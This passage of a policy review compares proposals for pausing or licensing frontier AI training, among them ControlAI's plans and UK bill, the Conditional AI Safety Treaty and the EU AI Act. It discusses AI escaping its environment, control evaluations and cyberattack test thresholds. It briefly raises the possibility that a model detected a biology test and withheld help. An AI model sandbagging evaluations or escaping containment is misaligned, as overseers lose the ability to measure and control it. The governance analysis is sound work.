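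Verified disclosure would also help enforce the nine-month rule. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every restriction on AI research needs such disclosure, including rules that don't mention compute, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

### Whether recalibration comes too late

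If a regime lowers its limit only after a model shows a dangerous ability, the change comes too late for that model. Aguirre warns against building systems before deciding whether they are unsafe, because their owners will be under great pressure to use them. This objection applies less to Dalrymple's plan, because his inspectors can pause the current run without waiting for the board.

A board needn't wait for the dangerous ability to appear, because smaller models can reveal an efficiency gain first. Suppose a regime caps runs at 10²⁵ FLOP and a dangerous ability needs 10²⁶. Inspectors later find that a run of 10²³ FLOP now performs as well as a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP did when the regime began. Training methods have become five times as efficient, so the ability should now need about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the cap. The board can then lower the cap before any permitted run has shown the ability.

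The limit would have to move quickly. If methods improve threefold a year, they use up the remaining factor of two in seven to eight months, and if they improve sixteenfold, in three months. A standing board that can vote within weeks would be fast enough, but a regulator that needs 12 to 24 months would be too slow.

The prediction could still be wrong. Some abilities appear suddenly, and Gundlach and colleagues found that certain inventions help more in large runs than in small ones, so tests on small models can understate the gain. A wide safety margin helps with both problems but forbids more harmless runs. Developers also have a reason to hide their discoveries, because reporting a better method would lower the cap for everyone, including themselves. Dalrymple's inspectors might notice the method during a run, but the developer would already be using it by then.

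Automated research could make all of this harder. IFP considers the possibility of jumps as large as the one Claude Mythos made in cybersecurity happening every week or even every day, too often for a board to hold a useful vote on each. IFP instead suggests deciding in advance which automated research activities are too risky and at what level, so that crossing a threshold prompts companies to move resources towards safety work or wider use of existing models. This would avoid arguments about the response, but it would still take time to decide whether a company had crossed the threshold. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that AI may pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees that it can do all of a company's coding.

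The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agrees with Heim and Koessler that compute thresholds should serve only as a first filter. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues for keeping that filter because alternatives such as the number of users predict capability less well and are often unavailable until a company has released the model. This is a good argument for updating the lower edge of a monitored band, but it doesn't show that moving the cap can replace a power to pause.

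Drafters must also decide whether a lowered cap applies to runs already under way. If it exempts them, developers will hurry to start large runs whenever they expect a vote. If it includes them, a developer could lose months of work on a harmless model because someone else found a better algorithm. A reasonable compromise would be to pause affected runs for testing and let them finish only if the model is safe under the precautions in place. Dalrymple's rules already contain most of what this requires, but not an explicit power to pause a run because the limit has changed.

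## ControlAI's A Narrow Path: national licensing regulators that can stop a run

Dalrymple's inspectors work only above a compute threshold, and Aguirre relies mainly on the courts for runs below his cap. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, would ban certain AI abilities however little compute a developer used, and would have each country empower a regulator to shut down the work. The idea goes back to a draft treaty that Andrea Miotti, the first-named author of the group's main plan, wrote while at the AI company Conjecture.

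### Miotti's 2023 treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes two thresholds. States would ban the development, use and possession of AI systems above the Moratorium Threshold, initially 10²⁴ FLOP, the same figure as MIRI's later cap. For systems between the Danger Threshold, initially 10²¹ FLOP, and the Moratorium Threshold, they would allow development only by organizations that can show they follow suitable safeguards, such as outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities.

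The treaty counts only 32-bit operations as FLOP. Developers do much of their training in less precise formats, so a developer could argue that most of a run doesn't count. MIRI's draft closes this gap by also counting lower-precision operations.

Miotti defines an algorithmic improvement as an advance that either cuts the compute, data, time or cost of developing advanced AI or makes AI more capable. The definition is sensible and broad, but no article requires anyone to report such an advance or to lower a threshold because of one. Instead, states acknowledge that dangerous AI will need less compute over time, and they meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. A year is a long time between reviews, given how fast methods have been improving.

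It is also unclear who makes the final decision on thresholds. The yearly conference reviews and discusses them, but it has no voting rule. A future international agency would be responsible for adjusting them, and could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. But states promise only to negotiate in good faith about creating this agency. Until it exists, the old thresholds presumably stay in place if the conference can't agree.

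Article II also requires states to prohibit human-level AI, superintelligence and other "highly dangerous" systems, regardless of how much compute is used to train them. A run at 6 × 10²³ FLOP that follows every safeguard in the monitored band therefore still becomes illegal if it produces a human-level model.

The treaty is weak on how to decide when that has happened. Miotti describes human-level AI as AI that matches people at a wide variety of intellectual tasks, which is so vague that governments could argue over whether it covers models already on sale. Each state would apply the ban to its own developers. States must rehearse emergency plans for halting a training run or withdrawing access to a model, but the treaty doesn't specify a test result that would oblige them to use those plans. If one state thinks another is tolerating a forbidden model, the two negotiate, and the treaty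 doesn't suspend the run in the meantime.

Another policy paper from that year, *Taking control* (2023), has similar tiers but no such protection in the lowest one. Above a danger threshold, a developer would have to give a regulator positive evidence that the risks are acceptably low. Below it, development would continue as usual until an international body called MAGIC lowered the threshold to account for new techniques. Because the threshold is set in compute, no one would be responsible for a dangerous model trained below it.

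### Four prohibitions and a regulator

*A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2024) keeps the ban on dangerous abilities and adds regulators to enforce it. In Phase 0, countries would pass laws and set up institutions meant to prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1 would add international institutions so that rivalry between states or a rogue developer couldn't undo the national laws. Phase 2 is for developing the science needed to build powerful AI that people can control.

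The national measures rest on four conditions:

- No AI may improve other AIs.
- No AI may be capable of breaking out of its environment, for example by getting from a test system onto the open internet.
- No AI may be unbounded, meaning that its developers can't show in advance what it will and won't do.
- No AI may reach a superhuman level at general tasks.

Barnett and colleagues describe the plan as a "defense in depth" that combines these prohibitions with licences based on compute thresholds and a duty to justify a system's safety. Aguirre considers it more centralized than his own plan, with categorical prohibitions where he prefers graduated restrictions.

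The proposed regulators could shut down a training run or a whole project, permanently revoke a licence, have a team dismissed and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases they could dissolve a company and auction its assets.

In an emergency, though, the regulator would call on the developer or its compute provider to turn the model off. A reader of the plan worried that companies would hesitate because a shutdown would be so costly to them. The reader suggested giving the regulator the switch and letting companies sue for damages if it shut a model down needlessly. The plan also includes controls built into chips, which might eventually give the regulator such a switch.

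Each country's regulator would license domestic training runs, whereas the MIRI draft requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve a run. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* also calls for countries to legislate first and then build support for a treaty. National regulators would therefore have to work without foreign inspectors for some time.

### The three licences

ControlAI turned these ideas into a short proposal for legislators, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, which was online by May 2025. The proposal describes three licences.

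| Licence | Who needs it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | A detailed plan for reducing risk, including how to shut the system down if the risk becomes unacceptable |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | Tracking hardware and checking who the customers are |
| Application | Developers building on a licensed model | Keeping changes within the safety rules, with automatic approval if capability doesn't rise significantly |

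The proposal has no compute cap, so a licensed developer could in principle train a model of any size. ControlAI mentions benchmarks of general intelligence alongside compute as a reason to regulate a model, but it gives no threshold scores and doesn't explain whether a model would have to meet both criteria to be regulated.

A data centre that can perform 10¹⁷ FLOP per second has roughly 100 H100 chips. Running continuously at full speed, it would take more than three years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Any developer that needs a training licence would therefore almost certainly be using a data centre that needs a compute licence. But many capable models, including DeepSeek-R1, would have fallen below the training threshold and needed no training licence.

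A board within the regulator, advised by a scientific group, could lower the threshold. ControlAI sets no timetable for this and no formula linking the threshold to better methods.

The clearest requirements apply before training starts, when the developer must present its plan. The regulator is also supposed to make sure that models are safe during and after development, but A Narrow Path sets no schedule for testing checkpoints. The application licence covers some later improvements, including fine-tuning that makes a licensed model significantly more capable. A developer seeking automatic approval would have a good reason not to test thoroughly for such a gain, so the regulator would need to run its own tests.

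### A forbidden ability below the licence threshold

Neither a licence nor a low compute total would protect a developer whose model breaks one of the prohibitions. ControlAI wants the prohibitions to bind "even models operating below regulatory thresholds". The regulator could take away the developer's licences, delete its AI systems and pursue criminal charges. The board could also order the shutdown of a model or an application.

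Deleting the system goes further than a pause order under the MIRI draft, because a pause order leaves the dangerous checkpoint with its developer. However, deletion works only if nobody has kept a copy.

Detecting the ability is harder. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The run needs no training licence, so the developer hasn't given anyone a safety plan and may not have tested the checkpoints. The data centre's operator knows who rented the chips, but not what the model can do. If the model can escape from its environment, the prohibition applies in full, but the regulator may not find out until the developer reports it or the model escapes.

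Even then, *A Narrow Path* gives the regulator powers but doesn't say it must use them. The paper sets no deadline for a decision, and a run continues if the board doesn't decide.

In the general version of the proposal, AI systems must not "be able to escape" their environments. ControlAI's version for the United Kingdom forbids only the escape itself. A checkpoint that breaks out during a controlled test, with nothing real at stake, would clearly violate the first wording but perhaps not the second. The general version is better for a tripwire, which is meant to stop a run before harm occurs. The British version also omits the sentence about deleting systems and prosecuting developers, though it keeps the board's power to order a shutdown.

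Both versions forbid AI systems to improve other AIs. This rule covers what a system does, so a model that could do excellent AI research but hadn't done any would comply. Both also prohibit unbounded AI without a safety case, which the general version explains as a robust argument that the AI won't use its worrying capabilities. A regulator that accepted such an argument could let a developer keep a model with a dangerous skill. The prohibition on AI that surpasses people at general tasks has no such exception.

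### Whether the regulator could be independent

Miotti and colleagues want regulators to be adequately independent of political decision-making. In a red-team study, which looks for ways a plan could fail, one critic doubted that this was realistic in China. The critic argued that China's AI regulators enforce rules selectively and in campaigns that follow Party priorities, and that a regulator who obstructed a favoured company would face pressure from central and local government and from business.

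In the critic's scenario, nobody openly breaks the treaty. The regulator overlooks some under-reporting on one run and a manipulated test on another, and such small concessions accumulate. Eventually a company gets close to superintelligence while the regulator is unaware or complicit.

Local officials could make matters worse because they benefit from investment and the prestige of a successful company. The critic compared this to China's campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017. Governments in the provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries, and they changed only when the central government sent its own inspectors.

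The critic also imagined a company training several models below the compute threshold, partly on grey-market chips, and merging them into a much more capable one. ControlAI's prohibitions would still cover the merged model, because they don't depend on compute. But a regulator that relied on the company's paperwork wouldn't notice it.

The suggested remedy is to aim for competence, transparency and outside supervision rather than insist on independence. China's civil nuclear industry is a precedent. Its national regulators are part of Party-led ministries, but the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects alongside them. This arrangement also seems a better basis for halting a run, because a government can't quietly ignore a test result that foreign inspectors have seen. Some of the international oversight planned for Phase 1 would have to start earlier.

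The regulator's independence is in doubt in Britain as well as in China. ControlAI's British proposal would turn the AI Security Institute, the UK's existing testing body, into an "independent" regulator under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute may be independent of AI companies, but a minister who wants a domestic company to succeed could still pressure it. Giving the board a fixed term and requiring it to publish the reasons for its decisions would help.

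### The objection to banning AI research by AI

Another critic, writing in October 2024, thought most of the four conditions reasonable but objected to the ban on AIs improving AIs. The plan would stop AI from playing a major role in AI research but allow trivial help, such as correcting a typo in code. The critic pointed out that much everyday programming falls in between, as when a programmer asks an assistant to write a function and then edits the result. The critic also expected companies to fight the rule, because it interferes with research, their main business, and thought any workable boundary would be either too restrictive to introduce or too weak to be useful.

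The critic also wasn't convinced that the rule added much safety. The rule is partly meant to prevent runaway AI self-improvement, but people disagree about how likely that is. It would also slow malicious developers, but the critic thought other measures could do that better. A simpler plan based on control evaluations, which test whether safeguards hold even when a model tries to get around them, would be much less burdensome.

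ControlAI replied that the ban covers only "found systems", which developers obtain through mathematical optimization. ControlAI said the ban exempts software that people write themselves, and so affects only a small part of what we call AI. The critic answered that nearly all useful AI systems today, including ChatGPT, are found systems in this sense. That's a strong answer, because the definition spares ordinary software but hardly helps an AI company whose engineers use a language model to write code.

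But the critic may have undervalued the benefit. Another reader thought the plan's main weakness was that regulating large data centres doesn't easily prevent algorithmic progress. Restricting automated research would at least stop AI systems from speeding up that progress, so it matters more to a plan that relies on compute thresholds than to one that relies on testing alone.

### The British bill of 2026

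ControlAI's more recent proposals give a minister much of the role it once planned for a regulator. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a parliamentary supporter of the campaign still recommended the AI Security Institute as regulator. But the draft law ControlAI wrote in 2026 assigns monitoring to the responsible minister, the Secretary of State.

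ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* says the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg supported the drafting. Alex Sobel, an MP from the governing Labour party, was due to present the bill on 8 September 2026 (MLex, 2026). He introduced it as a private member's bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* says such bills very rarely become law because Parliament has little time for them.

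ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage national security because of its ability to overpower or get around the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. The bill's prohibitions and monitoring rules include no training licence or compute cap. Compute providers chosen by the minister would record who uses their chips, how much they use and, where known, for what purpose. All providers would have to report suspected offences. These records and reports would help the government find illegal work, but the amount of compute used wouldn't determine whether the work is legal.

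The bill also lists four "precursor skills" that suggest a system is getting closer to superintelligence: carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the system can use it without meaningful human direction. Deliberately trying to materially improve one of these skills would count as facilitating superintelligence, an offence that carries up to life imprisonment.

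A developer who didn't intend the improvement could still be guilty of recklessness. If a checkpoint from a modest run turns out to be much better at hacking than anyone expected, the bill presumes that the run carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence. The prosecution would still have to show that the developer ignored the risk or went ahead where a reasonable person would have stopped, and the court must consider any failure to act on test results. If continuing is an offence, each further day of training is another offence. A developer with a worrying test result would therefore have a very strong reason to stop without waiting for an order.

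The developer couldn't rely much on containment either. A court would consider extra precautions meant to prevent superintelligence, but not those meant only to manage its risks once it exists. Under Dalrymple's rules, by contrast, better precautions can be enough to restart a paused run.

Under the bill's strict capability rule, a security company might commit a serious offence by training a model to break into clients' networks, even if it did so to help the clients fix weaknesses. Its good intentions would be no defence. Developers could also reasonably disagree about whether a particular result is a "material improvement" that requires them to stop. The term means whatever a relevant expert would consider a meaningful increase in the skill, and government thresholds would be evidence of one but not conclusive.

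The bill is more precise about automated AI research than the 2024 plan was. It bans AI from carrying out research with "material autonomy", which means the AI decides or substantially influences the goals or methods without a person approving them before each important stage. A programmer could therefore keep using an assistant for planned work. But the bill doesn't require the approval to be careful. Its definition of the precursor skills disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement, while its definition of automated research has no such wording. A company might comply by having an employee approve hundreds of AI-written plans a day.

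If a court convicts someone under the main prohibition, it must order the forfeiture of the relevant models, including partly trained ones and copies, and have them destroyed unless investigators need them as evidence. But a criminal trial can take far longer than a training run, so during the run the prohibition has to rely mainly on the threat of punishment.

An emergency shutdown power would be faster. ControlAI campaigned for one in March 2026. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that MPs from several parties proposed an amendment to a government bill that month. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* would let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data centre, or of a model hosted there, during an emergency. Such an order could stop a run regardless of its total compute, but only if the minister decides there is an emergency.

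## The Conditional AI Safety Treaty: a pause when safety institutes find the risk unacceptable

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty under which governments would act on the findings of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models. ControlAI's emergency amendment would instead leave a shutdown to a minister. The treaty has no compute cap and uses compute only to determine which models the institutes test. A developer could train a model of any size until the institutes found the risk unacceptable.

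The group first proposed the treaty in Time magazine in 2024. Under the proposal, states including at least the United States and China would agree in advance to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI gets too close to escaping human control. The group argued for agreeing early because, after another invention like the transformer, a few months of training might be enough to reach human-level AI. When a reader of *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a forum post sharing the article, asked for draft treaty language, none was public yet, but a paper was on the way.

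*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews other proposals and then recommends what a treaty should contain. It does not draft the treaty's articles, so it leaves open many procedural questions that MIRI's draft settles.

### Which models the institutes would test

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a compute threshold above which developers must accept audits, but don't suggest a number. The institutes would set the threshold, decide how to count compute, and revise both. Unlike some earlier proposals, the treaty wouldn't exempt an international research laboratory.

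Above the threshold, an institute or another public body would evaluate the model during development, at intervals the institutes approve. Evaluators would get grey-box or white-box access, which lets them examine some or all of the model's inner workings. Full access includes the parameters and the ability to fine-tune the model, so evaluators could run the thorough tests Heim and Koessler want. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and risk management. Failing those checks has no stated consequence, though an institute could presumably consider weak security when deciding whether the risk is unacceptable.

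The treaty requires tests only for models whose training compute reaches a threshold. If the institutes set that threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, cloud providers would report the compute used by the earlier example run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but nobody would have to test the model.

The institutes could bring such a run under oversight by lowering the threshold or adding other criteria, such as a model's estimated capabilities. The campaign group PauseAI includes that criterion in its proposal. But an estimate made before training wouldn't catch a run that produces a more capable model than its developer expected.

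Scholefield and colleagues expect that the institutes will have to revise the threshold as algorithms improve, but they don't give a formula or a timetable for doing so. If methods become three times as efficient each year and the institutes revise the threshold every two months, the effective compute it allows rises by about 20 per cent between revisions. With a 16-fold yearly gain, it rises by about 60 per cent, still far less than under a yearly review like the one in Miotti's treaty.

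### What pauses, and what ends the pause

If the institutes determine that a model poses an unacceptable risk, states must ensure that "its development is paused". This covers only that model, so other developers could continue, even with the same training method, until the institutes found against each of them. The Time article's halt is much wider. It covers all potentially unsafe training in every member state, so a single finding about a new method could stop a whole class of runs.

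The paper is also unclear about who would order a pause. In its abstract, a network of institutes has the authority to pause development, but in its recommendations, states are responsible for enforcing a pause. A government that ignored the institutes' finding would break the treaty, but the training run would continue in the meantime.

Scholefield and colleagues don't say what ends a pause. They want the institutes to be convinced that a model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk, so presumably a developer could resume by convincing them. The Time article suggests that companies could develop more general AI if they showed that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002 per cent a year, which it describes as the accepted threshold for nuclear reactors. The paper cites a US goal of keeping the chance of reactor core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year, a limit five times as high.

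Neither figure is much use, because nobody can currently measure the chance of losing control of a model that precisely. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK institute's view that evaluations can't certify a system as safe. A model that fails a test of a dangerous skill probably lacks the skill, but passing doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. A model that answers biology questions well, for instance, may not be able to help a novice build a weapon.

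This uncertainty exposes a gap in the recommendations, which call for the institutes to be convinced that a model is acceptable but require a pause only if they determine that it is unacceptable. An institute could easily reach neither conclusion, and the run would then continue. Several developers said in 2025 that they couldn't rule out that new models had crossed capability thresholds, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. The treaty should require a run above the threshold to stop unless the institutes are satisfied that the model is acceptable, which would put the burden of proof on the developer.

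### How the treaty compares with other proposals

Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review start with a compute threshold. They differ more over what happens to runs above it. Besides Miotti's work and PauseAI's proposal, the review covers plans by Tolga Bilge, who co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, and by groups led by Robert Trager and Duncan Cass-Beggs.

| Proposal | Oversight begins | Rule for larger or riskier models |
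|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10²¹ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP, only an international consortium may develop them |
| Bilge | 10²³ FLOP | A joint laboratory develops them, and nobody may exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Trager | 10²⁴ FLOP | No second threshold recorded |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ FLOP, alongside other criteria | No second threshold recorded |
| Cass-Beggs | Based on risk | A joint laboratory above "tolerable" risk, a ban above "unacceptable" risk |
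| Scholefield and colleagues | The institutes decide | No second threshold |

Reserving the largest or riskiest models for an international laboratory is fairly common, but only Bilge and Cass-Beggs would also ban some development outright. Cass-Beggs's ban would last until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available.

Many of the proposals use test results to decide whether a developer may continue. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty gives safety institutes an unusually large role, since they set the compute threshold, run the tests and decide what risk is unacceptable. The treaty therefore depends heavily on their competence and independence.

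### What the institutes could do in 2026

Neither the British nor the American institute can order a developer to stop training. The UK's AI Security Institute can't even compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The OECD's entry *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes the institute's mandate as conducting research, evaluating models and coordinating with other countries.

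The institute does have influence. After receiving a letter from it, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to push for major safeguards before Britain hosts the G20 summit in November 2027, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. The government announced another £120 million for the institute in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money will help the institute test models but won't give it power over what companies do with the results.

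In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommends that a new regulator, rather than a safety institute, have the power to pause high-risk training and testing. The report devotes a section to this missing "power to stop", and the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains the recommendation. Ministers would decide what risks society should accept, and the institute would supply the technical evidence.

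This seems a better division of work than the treaty's. Whether a model can break into a bank is a technical question, but how much of that risk to accept is a political decision, and elected ministers can answer to Parliament for it. But if the regulator had to wait for ministers to rule on each new ability, a run could continue for weeks, so ministers would have to set the limits in advance.

The American institute, formerly CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its recent history gives reason for caution about relying on such a body to trigger a halt. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the outcome to a struggle between presidential advisers and business leaders. The center seems to have tested the model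 days before it went offline, but its evaluations apparently had little effect on the decision. No one in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to the center.

In April the administration removed the center's new director after four days, and in June it stopped the center from publishing model assessments. Later in the year, the center's officials were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story. A longer version, HeadTopics' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some people quoted there think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. Even if it does, a body that answers to the White House is less likely to make a finding against a company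 the president favours.

Other American measures are voluntary too. The White House finalised a framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House hadn't released the text. Later guidance advises developers to shut down undesired behaviour and confirm containment before agents resume work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. That is a sensible condition for ending a pause, but companies don't have to follow it.

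China had no official national AI safety institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, but they cite research identifying five Chinese organisations that together perform similar functions. A treaty would have to specify whose finding counts. The EU can place binding duties on a model by designating it, but designation alone doesn't halt a training run.

### When two institutes disagree

Scholefield and colleagues refer to what "AISIs determine", but don't say whether one institute is enough to trigger a pause or all must agree. If one is enough, a Chinese institute could stop American runs, and the American center could stop Chinese ones. If all must agree, any government could protect its own companies by pressuring its own institute.

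In practice, the institute in the developer's country might decide alone. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who expect that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own jurisdiction. The other institutes would then have to accept its results. For an American model, an American center with few resources and little independence would run the decisive test.

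The British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but institutes don't always find the same things. Transformer points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one. A disagreement may therefore mean only that one institute tested more thoroughly. The treaty could require a short pause whenever any institute reports an unacceptable risk, while a second institute repeats the test with the same access.

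Joining the treaty would itself be a big concession for the leading states. A reader of *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, the Existential Risk Observatory's summary of the paper, compared the problem to persuading large polluters to accept costly limits on carbon emissions.

### Expert judgement or a fixed list

The Time article says it will be hard to tell when AI is too close to escaping control, and leaves that judgment to the institutes. One reader complained that this postponed the crucial part of the solution. States could instead agree on a list of test results that trigger a pause. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to write common minimum thresholds for all the leading companies, and their results suggest that a list would work for some dangers but not others.

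They made the most progress on hacking. Their lowest threshold uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A model crosses it if it completes the whole attack using at most 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes. The testers must decide in advance what software to run the model with and how many attempts it gets.

| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
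|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

A rule like this would have treated GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview alike, even though only OpenAI had its own formal cyber threshold. Whether a model has completed an attack is also hard to dispute.

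The threshold is met when the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. With the interval Anterola and colleagues chose, one success in ten attempts is enough, because it gives a lower bound of about 0.25 per cent. A single noisy attempt can therefore decide the result, although they say the rule prevents this. The result also depends on how many attempts are made. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has about a 60 per cent chance of failing all ten attempts. With 60 attempts, the chance that it fails them all drops to about 5 per cent.

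Crossing this threshold is meant to trigger stronger safeguards. A treaty that used it to trigger a halt would have stopped both models in April 2026. A more plausible trigger for a halt would be one of the higher levels that Anterola and colleagues sketch, such as breaking into well-defended targets without help, but they don't set scores for those levels.

They also estimate the harm from misuse by multiplying the number of attacks by the chance that each succeeds and the damage from each success. The result depends on who can use the model. On assumptions they admit are rough, public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year, and access would have to fall to about 1.5 per cent of the public level to bring the harm below $1 billion. Only internal use was clearly acceptable. This estimate is more useful for deciding whether to release a model than for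 deciding whether to halt a run, because a model still in training has no outside users. A treaty concerned with theft or loss of control would need other triggers for checkpoints.

Anterola and colleagues couldn't set a usable threshold for biological weapons. No independently validated test covers the whole process of making and using a weapon while leaving room for better models to score higher. There have also been almost no sophisticated attacks to check a risk estimate against. In Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4 improved experts' written plans by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below a threshold of 2 set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The differences may be noise, or the later model may have detected the test and withheld some help. A strict rule would have passed Opus 4.5 because it scored 0.03 below the threshold, but an expert panel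 could reasonably have asked for more evidence.

A company crosses their threshold for automated AI research if its models improve at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, Mythos Preview scored 161, up from 145 for Opus 4.5, which was released 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, or 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4. Mythos would have had to gain about 30 points, rather than 16, to cross the threshold.

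This seems too lenient for a tripwire. A year at twice the trend and three months at five times the trend both add 12 months of extra progress, but only the second crosses the threshold. The measure also lags, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge, because a model's score reflects progress made before that model could help with research.

A trigger based on expert judgement, like MIRI's "worrisome" standard, covers dangers that nobody foresaw but gives governments more room to resist a finding. With a fixed trigger, officials resisting a finding would have to dispute a published test result or openly refuse to act on it.

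The treaty could require a run to pause automatically when the model reaches a listed result, such as a specified success rate in a simulated attack. It could also let the institutes pause a run for dangers the list doesn't cover, even if the model passes every listed test. For biology, the institutes would have to rely mostly on judgement until better tests exist. Anterola and colleagues describe their cyber threshold as "verifiable now but not yet enforceable", because no body can compel the necessary audits across companies and punish violations. A treaty could create such a body, but it would also need to let that body test runs below the compute threshold when it has reason to suspect a listed ability.

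## EU and US state law: compute as a presumption and compute as a gate

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can already apply the EU's strictest AI rules to a model that falls below their compute threshold, based on the model's capabilities. The American state measures, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, start from a compute gate instead. Neither the EU nor California has a compute cap, and neither clearly lets an official stop a training run.

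### How the AI Act classifies a model

The AI Act's heaviest duties for model developers fall on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". A provider is, roughly, whoever develops a model and puts it on the European market. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission's concerns include biological and chemical incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

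Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, as consolidated in July 2026, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that this level will change as models improve. A changing level is a poor test of whether a model has reached a dangerous capability. Suppose a model trained in 2026 can guide a novice through making a pathogen. If much better models appear in 2027, the older one no longer matches the most advanced, although it is as dangerous as before.

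Designation can partly make up for this, because the Commission may also consider a model's impact. It must take account of the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, benchmark results, autonomy and the number of users (Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, a law firm's copy of the text). The annex doesn't mention biological weapons or any other specific danger, so officials who wanted to designate a model for one dangerous skill would have to build their case from the evaluation results.

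The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel, whose experts must be independent of AI companies. Under Article 90, the panel may send an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, regardless of how much compute the model used. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons, and the Commission may then investigate. But the Act doesn't oblige the panel to send an alert or the Commission to act on one, and it sets no deadline for a designation. While the Commission deliberates, a model below the threshold normally keeps its ordinary status.

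None of this applies to narrow models. Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission exempts models that can do only a narrow set of tasks. Its examples include models for transcribing speech, playing chess and modelling the weather, each trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. By the same reasoning, a model that only designs proteins or viruses would fall outside the rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission couldn't designate it however dangerous it was. This is a serious gap in biology, where a small model is especially likely to be dangerous.

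### What counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP

The guidelines count nearly all the compute that adds to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. A developer who builds on existing parameters must add the compute used to produce them. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, so the EU count avoids the loophole in Miotti's treaty, which counts only 32-bit operations.

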